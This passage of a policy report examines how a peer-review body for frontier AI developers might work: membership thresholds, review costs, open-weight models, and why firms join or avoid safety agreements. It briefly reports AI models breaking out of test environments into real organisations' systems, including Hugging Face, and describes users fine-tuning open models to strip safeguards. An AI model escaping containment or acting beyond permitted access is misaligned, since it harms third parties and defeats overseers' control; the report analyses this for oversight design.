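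These criteria are sensible for an association that wants its members to contribute something, but they are wrong for a review body because they would exclude developers with no process for stopping a dangerous release, the ones outsiders most want reviewed. INPO took every plant and judged its safety afterwards, so it could review Peach Bottom, which would never have been admitted on its safety record.

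The test also leaves companies to judge evidence from a potential competitor. Different bodies can classify the same company differently. Meta has passed the Forum's test and its revenue is far above $500 million, but it is not expected to be in SAFA's first round.

### Three invented developers

Three made-up companies show how far apart the tests can be.

The first is a closed laboratory with $20 billion in revenue. It used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train its best model and has published safety guidelines for years.

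The second is a two-year-old start-up. Its investors have put in billions, and it has spent $2 billion on development, including a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Its model is nearly as good as the laboratory's. It has only just begun to sell access, so its revenue last year was $20 million. It has published nothing about safety.

The third developer is a distiller, which trained its model mostly on the laboratory's outputs. Training took 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the legal threshold. The model is a few months behind the laboratory's and can do most of the same harm. It is cheap and popular, and brought in $600 million last year.

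| Developer | Over 10²⁶ operations? | Over $500 million in revenue? | Dangerous capability? | Would the Forum admit it? | Duties under the three state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Full |
| Start-up | Yes | No | Yes | Probably not yet | Basic |
| Distiller | No | Yes | Yes | Probably not | None |

The state laws impose full duties only on companies that pass both legal tests. The start-up and the distiller each pass only one, so neither gets the closer scrutiny. The FRONTIER Act would also miss both, because the start-up has spent enough to be "large" but earned too little, and the distiller has no frontier model under the bill's definition. King's either-or rule would help with the start-up if Congress applied it to the lower tier as well as the top one, but only his capability trigger would catch the distiller.

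Capability is the only test that picks out all three, but a body can't run specialist tests on every AI company. It could start with measures that are easier to check. Any developer that crossed the compute or revenue line, or whose model did unusually well on public benchmarks, would get a short screening test, and a bad result would lead to a full review. Some developers would be screened unnecessarily, such as a big software company with a modest model, but they would only have to take the short test.

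### What review costs a small developer

Few public figures exist for the cost of reviewing an AI developer, so this estimate starts from INPO's reviews, which put twenty people on site for two weeks, or 40 person-weeks. If an experienced AI engineer costs $10,000 a week, the visit would cost $400,000, not counting preparation or any testing of models. If the company's own staff spend as much time on the review as the visitors do, at the same weekly cost, the total would be $800,000.

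The review would cost 0.004 per cent of the large laboratory's revenue and 4 per cent of the start-up's. But the start-up has spent $2 billion on development, and the review would add only 0.04 per cent to that, so a company that can afford to train a frontier model can afford a review. Finding the staff may be harder, since the start-up might have ten employees who understand its safety work, and a review would occupy most of them for a fortnight.

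The cost would be much harder to bear for a company with $5 million in revenue that adapts other people's models for hospitals or law firms. Most such companies have no reason to join a body for frontier developers. A few might, because a small team can now make a very capable model by distillation. California's legislature found in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that the state may then need another law.

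Testing models for dangerous abilities would add to the cost. According to King, an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, the government's testing centre. That sum was for a national centre and can't be converted into a cost per developer, but it suggests that few start-ups could build such a facility themselves.

### Would membership rules protect the incumbents?

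David Sacks bases his charge of regulatory capture on the fixed costs of compliance. The founders of a private body could also favour themselves in ways that have little to do with cost if they set its membership criteria and thresholds. If customers came to treat membership as a mark of safety, a rejected rival would lose sales.

The big companies' apparent support for some of these rules is weak evidence of regulatory capture. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* records that OpenAI endorsed SB 315. OpenAI also released a governance framework designed to fit the three state laws on the day the Illinois House passed the bill. But SB 315's most expensive duty, a yearly independent audit, applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so OpenAI was endorsing a cost that its smallest rivals would not pay.

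Several remedies are available, and most of them already exist in some law or bill.

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both place more duties on larger developers. Under SB 53, every frontier developer has to publish a short report with each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large ones must also publish a full safety framework and follow it. The FRONTIER Act, which has three tiers, would require a large developer to hire an auditor to confirm that it follows its own framework. A very large developer would also need a licensed verifier to judge every six months whether the framework is good enough. King compares the auditor's job to checking that a student has answered the question, and the verifier's to marking the argument.

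Tiers based on revenue give a start-up the lightest treatment even when its model is nearly as dangerous as a large laboratory's. It would make more sense to spare small companies paperwork and frequent visits, but test their models as hard as anyone else's.

New York and Illinois charge the cost of running their laws only to large developers, in pro rata shares, but don't specify what the shares are proportional to. The basis would matter a great deal to a peer-review body. Suppose one costs $30 million a year and the three invented companies are its only members. Equal shares would be $10 million each, which is half the start-up's revenue. If they paid in proportion to revenue, the start-up would owe about $29,000, the distiller $870,000 and the laboratory $29.1 million. The body would then get 97 per cent of its money from one member, and would find it hard to displease that member. It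 could reduce the problem by giving each company one vote regardless of what it pays, and by collecting dues several years ahead.

The body, or CAISI, could test every member's models in a shared facility, so that a start-up wouldn't need its own biology and cybersecurity laboratories. King thinks CAISI could supply methods that government and industry both trust. A start-up would probably be more comfortable giving its unreleased model to a government laboratory than to a body funded by its rivals.

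If a company has to join only once its model passes a threshold for dangerous capabilities, a newcomer can grow without any membership costs until then. The obligation would arrive suddenly, perhaps just before an important launch, so the newcomer would need time to prepare. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which one chamber had passed, gives a newly large company 90 days before its audit duty begins.

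Together, these measures address most of the objection about cost, but not the one about control, because a founding company can charge low fees and still set the threshold just below a competitor's next model. To prevent that, people with no stake in a founding company would need to set the thresholds and hear appeals. The body would also need to admit any developer that met its published criteria, and turning away a qualified rival would invite an antitrust claim anyway.

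### What reviewers would examine

A body that looked only at released models would miss the best ones, which developers first use internally, often for months, to write code and do research. ARI argues that oversight should cover internal use because models can become dangerously capable before the public has access to them. State laws partly cover it. California requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally and to send the state a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set.

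Peer review should also cover training runs. A model in training may already be running programs and using tools, so a mistake in confining it can cause harm before there is a product to test. Under the state laws, a company counts as a frontier developer once it has begun training a frontier model, but the public report isn't due until the model goes to customers. A peer reviewer could visit during training, as INPO's evaluators visit a working plant, and ask who monitors the run and who can stop it.

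Peer reviewers can easily overlook outside contractors. Developers hire specialist firms such as Irregular to test whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. In 2026, during security tests run with Irregular, AI models broke into the systems of real organisations. A reviewer who examined only the finished model, or only the developer's own offices, would have had no reason to ask how the contractor had set up the test environment or whether it was cut off from the internet.

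The state laws might not require a developer to disclose such a case. Under SB 53, giving a model to an outside firm mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it, so the developer doesn't have to publish a report first. This exception usefully makes outside testing easier, but the duty to report incidents mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. A developer would probably not have to report a break-in that hurt nobody and cost a few million dollars.

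Illinois comes closer to covering contractors. Its audits begin in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). The engrossed text requires the auditor to assess the developer's internal controls, including how its contractors carry them out. This covers contractors only through the developers that hire them, much as offshore operators are responsible for the drilling firms they hire.

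A review body could also inspect the test firms. It would look at how they isolate a model, who monitors it during a test and how quickly someone can shut it down. One inspection would serve every member that used the firm, so small developers wouldn't each have to check it. SAFA's reported plan to accredit auditors and set security requirements for them would be a good starting point.

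## Can developers of open-weight models be reviewed in the same way?

Reviewers could treat an open-weight developer like any other when they examine its training runs, internal use and outside contractors, because these all come before a model's release. The difference begins when the developer publishes the weights, because it then has no more control over the copies than anyone else.

The same company can release both open-weight and closed models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as open-weight models. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in the same week of August 2025 as GPT-5, a closed model that scored far higher. A review body therefore needs rules for open-weight releases from any company.

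### What publication changes

A model's weights are files. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Running it takes more equipment, perhaps sixteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, but at $2 per chip-hour those cost $32 an hour to rent. A downloaded copy runs without any connection to the developer. If the developer deletes the download page, existing copies still work, and if it publishes a safer version, people can keep using the old one. A licence can forbid misuse, but criminals will ignore it.

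The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for the British government and uses open weights in some of its safety research. But AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) calls the risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" once a developer releases the weights of a dangerously capable model.

People also change the models they download, usually for ordinary reasons. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* reports that the finance company Ramp and the accounting firm EY are adapting Nvidia's open models to work on financial documents. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* noted that people had also adapted numerous open-weight models to perform harmful tasks or to switch off their safeguards. A reviewer who tested the original model has not tested any of these versions.

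So far, safeguards don't survive such changes well. Researchers have some hope for "unlearning", which tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a trained model, but according to the same update, a little further training can reverse it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls unlearning promising but early-stage. A year after the update, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still found that off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail across the range of changes a user could make.

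Safeguards in open models are still worth having, because many users have neither the skill nor the motive to remove them, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out. Closed models can be tampered with too. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites several studies in which researchers did this through customer fine-tuning services, but the developer of a closed model can shut such a service down.

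### The review, item by item

Reviewers have to examine an open-weight developer's training security before it releases the model. Theft matters, as it does at a closed laboratory, even though the developer plans to publish the weights. Before release, a thief could take an early version without safeguards or a model that the developer would have decided not to publish. Sabotage matters more than at a closed laboratory, because a hidden flaw planted during training would be in every downloaded copy, and the developer couldn't repair those copies.

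Capability tests also need to come before release, and they are harder because other people can modify the model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* would have developers consider the whole range of versions that others might make. Auditors would need full access to the weights and the model's internal states, and they would test what the model could do after a capable adversary had adapted it. A closed laboratory might reasonably give auditors less access, since its customers never get the weights.

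If a developer stays out of the review body, its open-weight models are easier to test after publication than a closed model would be, because testers don't need the developer's permission. AISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro without using either developer's service. CAISI also assessed GLM-5.2 and judged that it probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model when it was released. But testing after publication can only help defenders learn what to prepare for.

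Reviewers would have fewer safeguards to examine in an open-weight model. A closed developer can filter dangerous requests and answers, but only the safeguards trained into the weights come with a downloaded model. The useful test is how much effort it takes to remove those safeguards, which may currently be very little. AISI says safeguards barely impeded its tests of recent open models. When AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the model helped with offensive cyber operations without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

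A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it. Outsiders can't easily check this from the published files. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Reviewers inside the company could look at the data, so a review has some value even when everyone already has the model.

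Developers can't monitor people who run private copies of an open-weight model, so reviewers would have no monitoring of those users to check. But many open-weight developers also sell access to their models through their own service, and reviewers could check the monitoring there as they would at Anthropic.

Developers of open-weight models can still do some incident response. They can't cut off an attacker who has a private copy, but they can take reports, publish a corrected version and tell the companies that run their model which version to stop using. Reviewers could check that someone is responsible for this work, and whether the developer can recognise modified versions of its own model. *Open Technical Problems* treats this kind of tracing as a safeguard in its own right, though it is still hard to do.

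Withdrawal is the only item that reviewers would have to drop entirely. They would have to ask instead who can delay or cancel publication, and whether anyone has ever done so. A developer can reduce the problem by offering a model through its own service for some weeks before publishing the weights, so that outsiders can study the model while it can still be withdrawn. When AISI wrote in July, it already knew that Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights at the end of the month.

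### Who leads, and how far behind they are

PYMNTS reports that Chinese companies led in open weights for most of 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first on 3 December, and the best American model was Amazon's Ergo, released two days earlier. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba also publish strong models, and Nvidia and the start-up Reflection released new ones in the autumn.

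Open models' lag is usually measured as the time since a closed model first did as well as the best open model does now. Epoch AI averaged this lag over the first five months of 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The lag was four months when Epoch counted an open model as level with a closed one if the difference could plausibly be statistical noise, and six months when it required the open model to score strictly higher. AISI tested only cyber skills and warns against drawing conclusions about anything else. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* has since used Epoch's cyber index.

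| Measured by | Date in 2026 | Subject | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | General ability | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| AISI | July | Cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October | Cyber only | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December | General ability | 3 months (6 for the best American model) |

AISI's figure was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed on its tests. Barry's figure comes from different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again. Raschka's figure depends heavily on the day of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later, because no better open model had appeared.

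The real gap between open and closed models is probably larger than the general figures suggest. Epoch suspects that open-weight developers tune their models more heavily to public benchmarks, and closed laboratories don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public and private tests and estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

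A model can be well behind the most capable models and still be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October experiment in which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers publish such fixes before users receive the update.

The state laws' compute threshold could miss strong open models. Epoch estimates that the open model Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about a seventeenth of the legal threshold. Newer models may have used far more compute.

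### The argument over open weights

On 24 July 2026, a group of companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter defending open weights. By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Amazon, SpaceX and the French developer Mistral. Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. Anthropic, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba are not among the signatories.

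The signatories argue that open weights keep a few companies from controlling AI and let customers run models on their own machines with their own data. They also want many researchers to be able to look for flaws, as programmers do with open-source software. They concede that developers can't control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but they don't think this justifies a ban.

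The letter's signatories favour rigorous evaluation, and a review is not a ban. But they also prefer protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which would be hard to reconcile with a review that has to happen before any harm is possible. It is unclear how many of them would accept such a review.

Three days after the letter, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to build and share open security tools. The Alliance also lobbies governments to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", as Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* puts it. The Next Web's *A Chinese model saved Hugging Face* reports that it began with 37 members, and Nvidia now counts over 120. Members include Microsoft, Mistral, the Canadian developer Cohere and SpaceXAI, as well as Amazon, which joined after the launch. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese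 developers are not on its published roster. Its published plans do not include members inspecting one another, so the Alliance is no substitute for a review body.

Its supporters' best evidence comes from an attack that same month. OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attackers' code with commercial AI tools, the tools' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers to go through more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion.

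The episode shows that defenders can urgently need a capable model that won't refuse their requests. It is weaker evidence that everyone should have one, because a closed developer could give trusted security teams a less restricted version. The teams would need to arrange that access before an attack.

Critics stress that publication is irreversible. Amodei argues that more capable open models become harder to control because developers can't revoke or update them. Papadatos, of the risk-research group SaferAI, told The Next Web, in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He thinks attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers can also study an open model to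 find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

Companies on both sides have money at stake. Axios points out that Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs its chips, while cheap open models threaten the prices that Anthropic and OpenAI can charge. OpenAI signed the letter despite this threat to its prices.

Both sides agree that a developer can't take weights back after releasing them. They disagree about whether a release helps attackers or defenders more, which probably depends on the model. An open model that finds simple bugs may help defenders more than attackers, because defenders can fix the bugs. One that helps a novice make a pathogen would do much less for defenders. Reviewers could at least find out which kind of model it is before its release.

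### Three designs for a review

Applying the same criteria to every developer would be the simplest design and would look fair, but open-weight developers can't monitor or withdraw a model once others have copies of it. No open-weight release would pass if the body required both. If the body skipped those criteria, an open-weight developer could earn the same result as a closed one despite having fewer protections. A company could also pass because of the filters around its own service, then publish the weights without them. Reviewers would also miss modified versions of the model.

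A separate review before release would suit open-weight models better. The developer would hand over the finished model some weeks before publication, and specialists would test the most dangerous version they could make from it. If that version crossed the body's threshold, the developer would have to fix the problem, keep the model closed or publish a weaker one.

This review would miss anything that changed later. Someone might find a better way to adapt the model a year after release, when neither the reviewers nor the developer could do anything about it. The threshold for approval could depend on how much danger a release adds to what is already available, which sensibly avoids blocking a model that makes no difference. But if a holdout publishes something dangerous, a member's equally dangerous model then adds little, and each release makes the next easier to justify. A fixed upper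 limit would prevent that, but it would hold members back when others aren't restricted.

Rival developers could help to write the tests, but the body's permanent staff or a government laboratory should run them and decide on the result. An engineer from a closed laboratory would have a commercial interest in delaying a much cheaper open-weight competitor. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI estimated a cost of $12.50 per task for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 28 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

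The third design would review the companies that host open models or adapt them. Few users own sixteen high-end chips, so many rent access from a host, which can monitor customers, block an attacker and stop offering a model. The parts of the review that cover those actions would then apply again. Hosts are already an important way for businesses to get open models. Reflection, for example, launched its models with more than 40 partners, including Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft. A company that adapts a model could show reviewers that it had repeated the safety tests afterwards.

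This design would miss private copies, which a serious attacker would probably prefer. A customer turned away by one host could also go to a host outside the body. And a host knows little about how the developer trained the model, so it can't make up for a missing review.

The second and third designs work best together. The developer would be responsible for the decision to publish, and the host for what its customers do. That still wouldn't cover an attacker with a private copy of a model that nobody reviewed before release. SAFA's first round isn't expected to go even this far. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models doesn't so far cover open ones.

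## Which developers have stayed out of AI safety agreements, and why?

Meta isn't expected to be in SAFA's first round, but it has joined three other safety agreements since 2023. Most large developers have likewise joined some agreements and stayed out of others. Of fourteen leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic have joined five prominent agreements and are also planning SAFA.

### Who joined what

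The oldest of the five is the Frontier Model Forum, which has six members. The broadest is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company promised to publish a policy for finding and limiting severe risks from its models, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep those risks below limits it had set. Four more companies joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

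The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. The code is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the most capable models.

Six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. On 9 November, ten companies and the leaders of six countries signed the Paris call for AI safety and security. The ten companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warning of dangers and shut their systems down when things go wrong, BetaKit reported. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), citing the Canadian prime minister's office, lists all ten. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the developers' tests should cover both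 malicious use and loss of control, and results that aren't sensitive would go in a public directory. The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions.

The EU column below follows the Commission's list of August 2025. The Paris call is still open to new signatories.

| Developer | Forum | Seoul, 2024 | EU code, 2025 | White House accord, Sept 2026 | Paris call, Nov 2026 | SAFA, as planned |
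|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Founder |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Founder |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Founder |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Not in first round |
| xAI | No | Yes | Safety chapter only | Yes | No | Undecided |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Undecided |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Undecided |
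| Nvidia | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Undecided |
| Mistral | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Undecided |
| Cohere | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Undecided |
| Z.ai | No | Yes | No | No | No | Undecided |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba | No | No | No | No | No | Undecided |

A "yes" in the Seoul column shows only that a company made the promise. Twenty companies had done so by December 2025, but METR found only twelve with a published safety policy, and only eight of those policies set conditions for halting development. Mistral and Z.ai are among the signatories that METR did not list.

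### The White House accord

Semafor and Politico reported that Mark Zuckerberg drafted the accord, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The idea came from a conversation with the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner for China's president. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before a White House lunch the following week, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support for it.

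The result is one page long. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* sets out its four layers:

- Each company monitors what its models can do, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and keeps them from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
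- An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of findings.

The accord originally had no penalties and no timeline. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor and no single method of testing, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody announced any means of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

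Some deadlines followed on 3 December, when officials met the six companies. (xAI is now part of SpaceX, which attended in its place.) Reuters reported the dates from a White House statement:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
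| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The deadlines let outsiders see when a company has done nothing, but not whether its auditor is any good, because each company still hires its own. Still, all six signatories attended and accepted dates that weren't in the original text, so a weak agreement can become somewhat stronger without losing members.

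### Refusal, exclusion and lack of reach

A developer may be absent because it refused to join, because the organisers left it out, or because they had no hold over it.

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the EU code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed the safety chapter but described other requirements as "profoundly detrimental to innovation".

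A company that refuses to sign the code is still regulated under the AI Act, much as brokers who declined to join the NASD were still regulated. Signatories can show that they obey the Act by following the code, while other companies have to show it another way, such as by comparing their own measures with the code's. The Commission has told non-signatories to expect more requests for information. The Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a general-purpose model provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Meta, which hasn't signed the code and had revenue of about $165 billion in 2024, the maximum would be nearly $5 billion.

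The best-documented case of exclusion is SAFA's first round, which is expected to leave out Meta and many open-weight developers. It is hard to tell whether Meta is being excluded or is refusing to join. ETV Bharat reported that Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, but there is no sign that SAFA's founders have offered him a place. Developers that publish their weights can still be willing to accept outside testing, since Mistral, Cohere and the image-model company Black Forest Labs all signed the Paris call. It is less clear how they would keep the call's promise to shut systems down once others have downloaded their models.

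DeepSeek's dispute with Italy's data protection authority shows how limited a regulator's power over a foreign developer can be. In January 2025, the authority asked how DeepSeek handled Italians' personal data, and the company replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, but anyone in Italy could still download DeepSeek's model weights. The dispute was about privacy, but a private American safety body would have even less authority over a Chinese developer than Italy's regulator had.

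Some Chinese developers have signed safety agreements, however. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, was one of the original Seoul signatories, and two other Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed separate safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. An international agreement may therefore attract companies that wouldn't join an American one.

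A developer that hasn't signed an agreement doesn't necessarily object to it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch, but neither company signed the accord. Microsoft signed the Paris call six weeks later. Google has not signed the Paris call, although it is helping to found SAFA.

### How the plan for a public-private body stalled

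Meta and Nvidia would have had less choice about joining if the White House had carried out its own plan. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that in August 2026 officials were circulating a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for companies that build state-of-the-art models. According to Constantin's (2026) *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, the administration was considering two industry-run designs by early September, and Zuckerberg had reportedly telephoned Trump about the proposal.

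李 blames Zuckerberg and Huang for the stall, and Stan blames a lack of support inside the administration. The Wall Street Journal's later account also names Elon Musk. NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang Convinced Trump Not To Set*, which relays the Journal's account, says each of the three men raised objections with Trump in a separate conversation. These accounts are compatible, because officials reportedly told AI executives that calls from chief executives to the president were making agreement difficult.

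An earlier dispute is a reason for some caution about how much influence these men had. In May, Trump shelved a different order, which would have given the government up to 90 days with the most powerful models before their release. Semafor's *Musk, Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* credited Musk, Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks with persuading the White House to drop it. But Musk and Meta said Trump had spoken to them only after making his decision, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed new regulation in September, but the claim that they stopped the second order rests mostly on unnamed sources.

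### What the objectors said

Zuckerberg argued on X that "every lab has the responsibility and incentive" to train its models at a safe pace, and can take the necessary steps itself. He pointed out that Meta had slowed work on its Muse model without first asking its rivals to do the same. Meta's example shows that a company can act alone, but companies may not do so often enough, because a developer bears only part of the harm from its mistakes. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, Hugging Face had to contain the attack.

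Huang's objection was broader. "We don't need new laws," he said, according to NDTV Profit. "We don't need new regulations." He thinks that existing law can prevent the worst outcomes and that the industry can improve safety without slowing down.

According to the Journal, all three men also feared the body would give more power to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This is their best argument, since whoever sets the body's thresholds can use them against competitors. But stopping the government's plan made the problem worse, because it left those three companies to plan SAFA without government oversight.

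Musk suggested instead that the leading developers examine one another's models before release, according to TRT Haber's *Musk ve Zuckerberg yapay zeka düzenleme planlarını geciktirmek için Trump ile görüştü*. This is closer to INPO's method than anything reported about SAFA. He objected to a new authority over AI developers, not to peer review itself.

Sacks had a different worry about the May order. He warned that a voluntary review could one day become compulsory, Gulf News reported. A company with this fear might refuse even an easy commitment. Yet Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the September accord, which includes the sentence "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations," according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. These three companies, at least, cared less about the prospect of later regulation than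 about what they had to accept now and who would be in charge.

### Do demanding agreements attract fewer members?

A one-page accord drew Meta, xAI and Nvidia, while a more demanding body began with three companies. Political scientists have found a similar pattern in treaties. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that countries mostly sign treaties that require little of them. They were responding to scholars who had noticed that countries mostly keep their treaties, even without punishment, and had concluded that punishment was seldom needed.

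One way to measure an agreement's depth is by how far it makes members depart from what they would have done without it. A deep agreement gives each member more to gain by cheating, so it needs stronger enforcement. On this view, perfect compliance with a shallow agreement is no evidence that a deep one would work.

The White House accord looks shallow by this measure, because AP found that the companies were already taking some of its steps or had promised to. If all six hire an auditor by the December deadline, that will be weak evidence that they would accept a reviewer who could delay a launch. The Seoul commitments also look shallow, since most signatories had published no conditions for halting development.

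But comparing the accord with SAFA is a poor test. Zuckerberg wrote the accord, so it is no surprise that Meta signed it, and a lunch with the president is a strong incentive to sign. SAFA hasn't issued a general invitation, so the fact that it has only three founders doesn't show that other developers considered its terms and declined. It also hasn't published any obligations yet, and the claim that it is more demanding rests on a press report.

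The EU code is the strongest evidence against a simple trade-off. It is far more detailed than the accord, but seven of the fourteen developers in the table signed it in full and xAI signed part of it, while six signed the accord. The difference is that the AI Act applies to a company whether or not it signs the code, so much of the cost of compliance is unavoidable, and signing can make compliance easier to prove.

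In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs and his colleagues argued that an agreement often ends up deeper if it starts with the countries that want the most cooperation and admits others gradually. They reasoned that reluctant founders would weaken the initial terms. This supports starting SAFA with three willing companies, but the approach works only if outsiders later have a reason to join on the founders' terms.

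### When joining pays

A developer that cares only about its own interests will join a review body if

private benefits + shared safety + penalty for staying out > cost of review + cost of delay + cost of disclosure.

Private benefits include attracting customers who prefer a reviewed supplier and having reviewers catch faults early. "Shared safety" means the developer's own gain from the reduction in industry-wide risk that its joining brings. The penalty could be a lost contract or more expensive insurance. Disclosure is a risk to the developer because reviewers from rival companies may learn something they can use.

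A hypothetical developer that launches two models a year would pay $2 million to have both reviewed and tested. Each launch would slip by two weeks, and each lost week would cost $5 million in profit, so delay would cost $20 million. The developer values the secrets it might lose at $8 million. Joining would therefore cost it $30 million a year.

In return, membership brings the developer $12 million of extra profit. It also takes 0.1 percentage points off the yearly chance of an accident that would shut down the whole industry. Such a shutdown would cost this developer $3 billion, so the reduction is worth $3 million a year to it. There is no penalty for staying out. Joining would cost the developer $30 million for a benefit of $15 million, so it stays out.

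That is a bad result for the industry. A shutdown would cost the other developers a total of $60 billion, so having this developer join would be worth $60 million a year to them. The industry as a whole would gain $75 million, at a cost of $30 million, before counting any benefit to the public. Zuckerberg is right that each developer has an incentive to be safe, but in this example the developer would receive less than a twentieth of the shared benefit.

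The example also shows which changes would bring the developer in:

- A penalty of more than $15 million a year would be enough, such as the loss of a government contract that earns $20 million.
- Faster reviews would also work if they cut the total delay from four weeks a year to less than one. Reviewers could do much of the work during training.
- Perfect secrecy would not be enough by itself, because joining would still cost $22 million.
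- The developer would join without any penalty if it believed that its membership lowered the chance of a shutdown by more than 0.6 percentage points.

The last case resembles the American nuclear utilities' situation after Three Mile Island, though the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the utilities' insurers also pushed them to join.

The same rule explains why a company might sign the White House accord. Suppose signing means hiring an auditor for $2 million, but doesn't delay launches or reveal anything to rivals. If goodwill in Washington is worth $5 million to the company, it should sign even if the accord does nothing for safety.

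### When a coalition holds together

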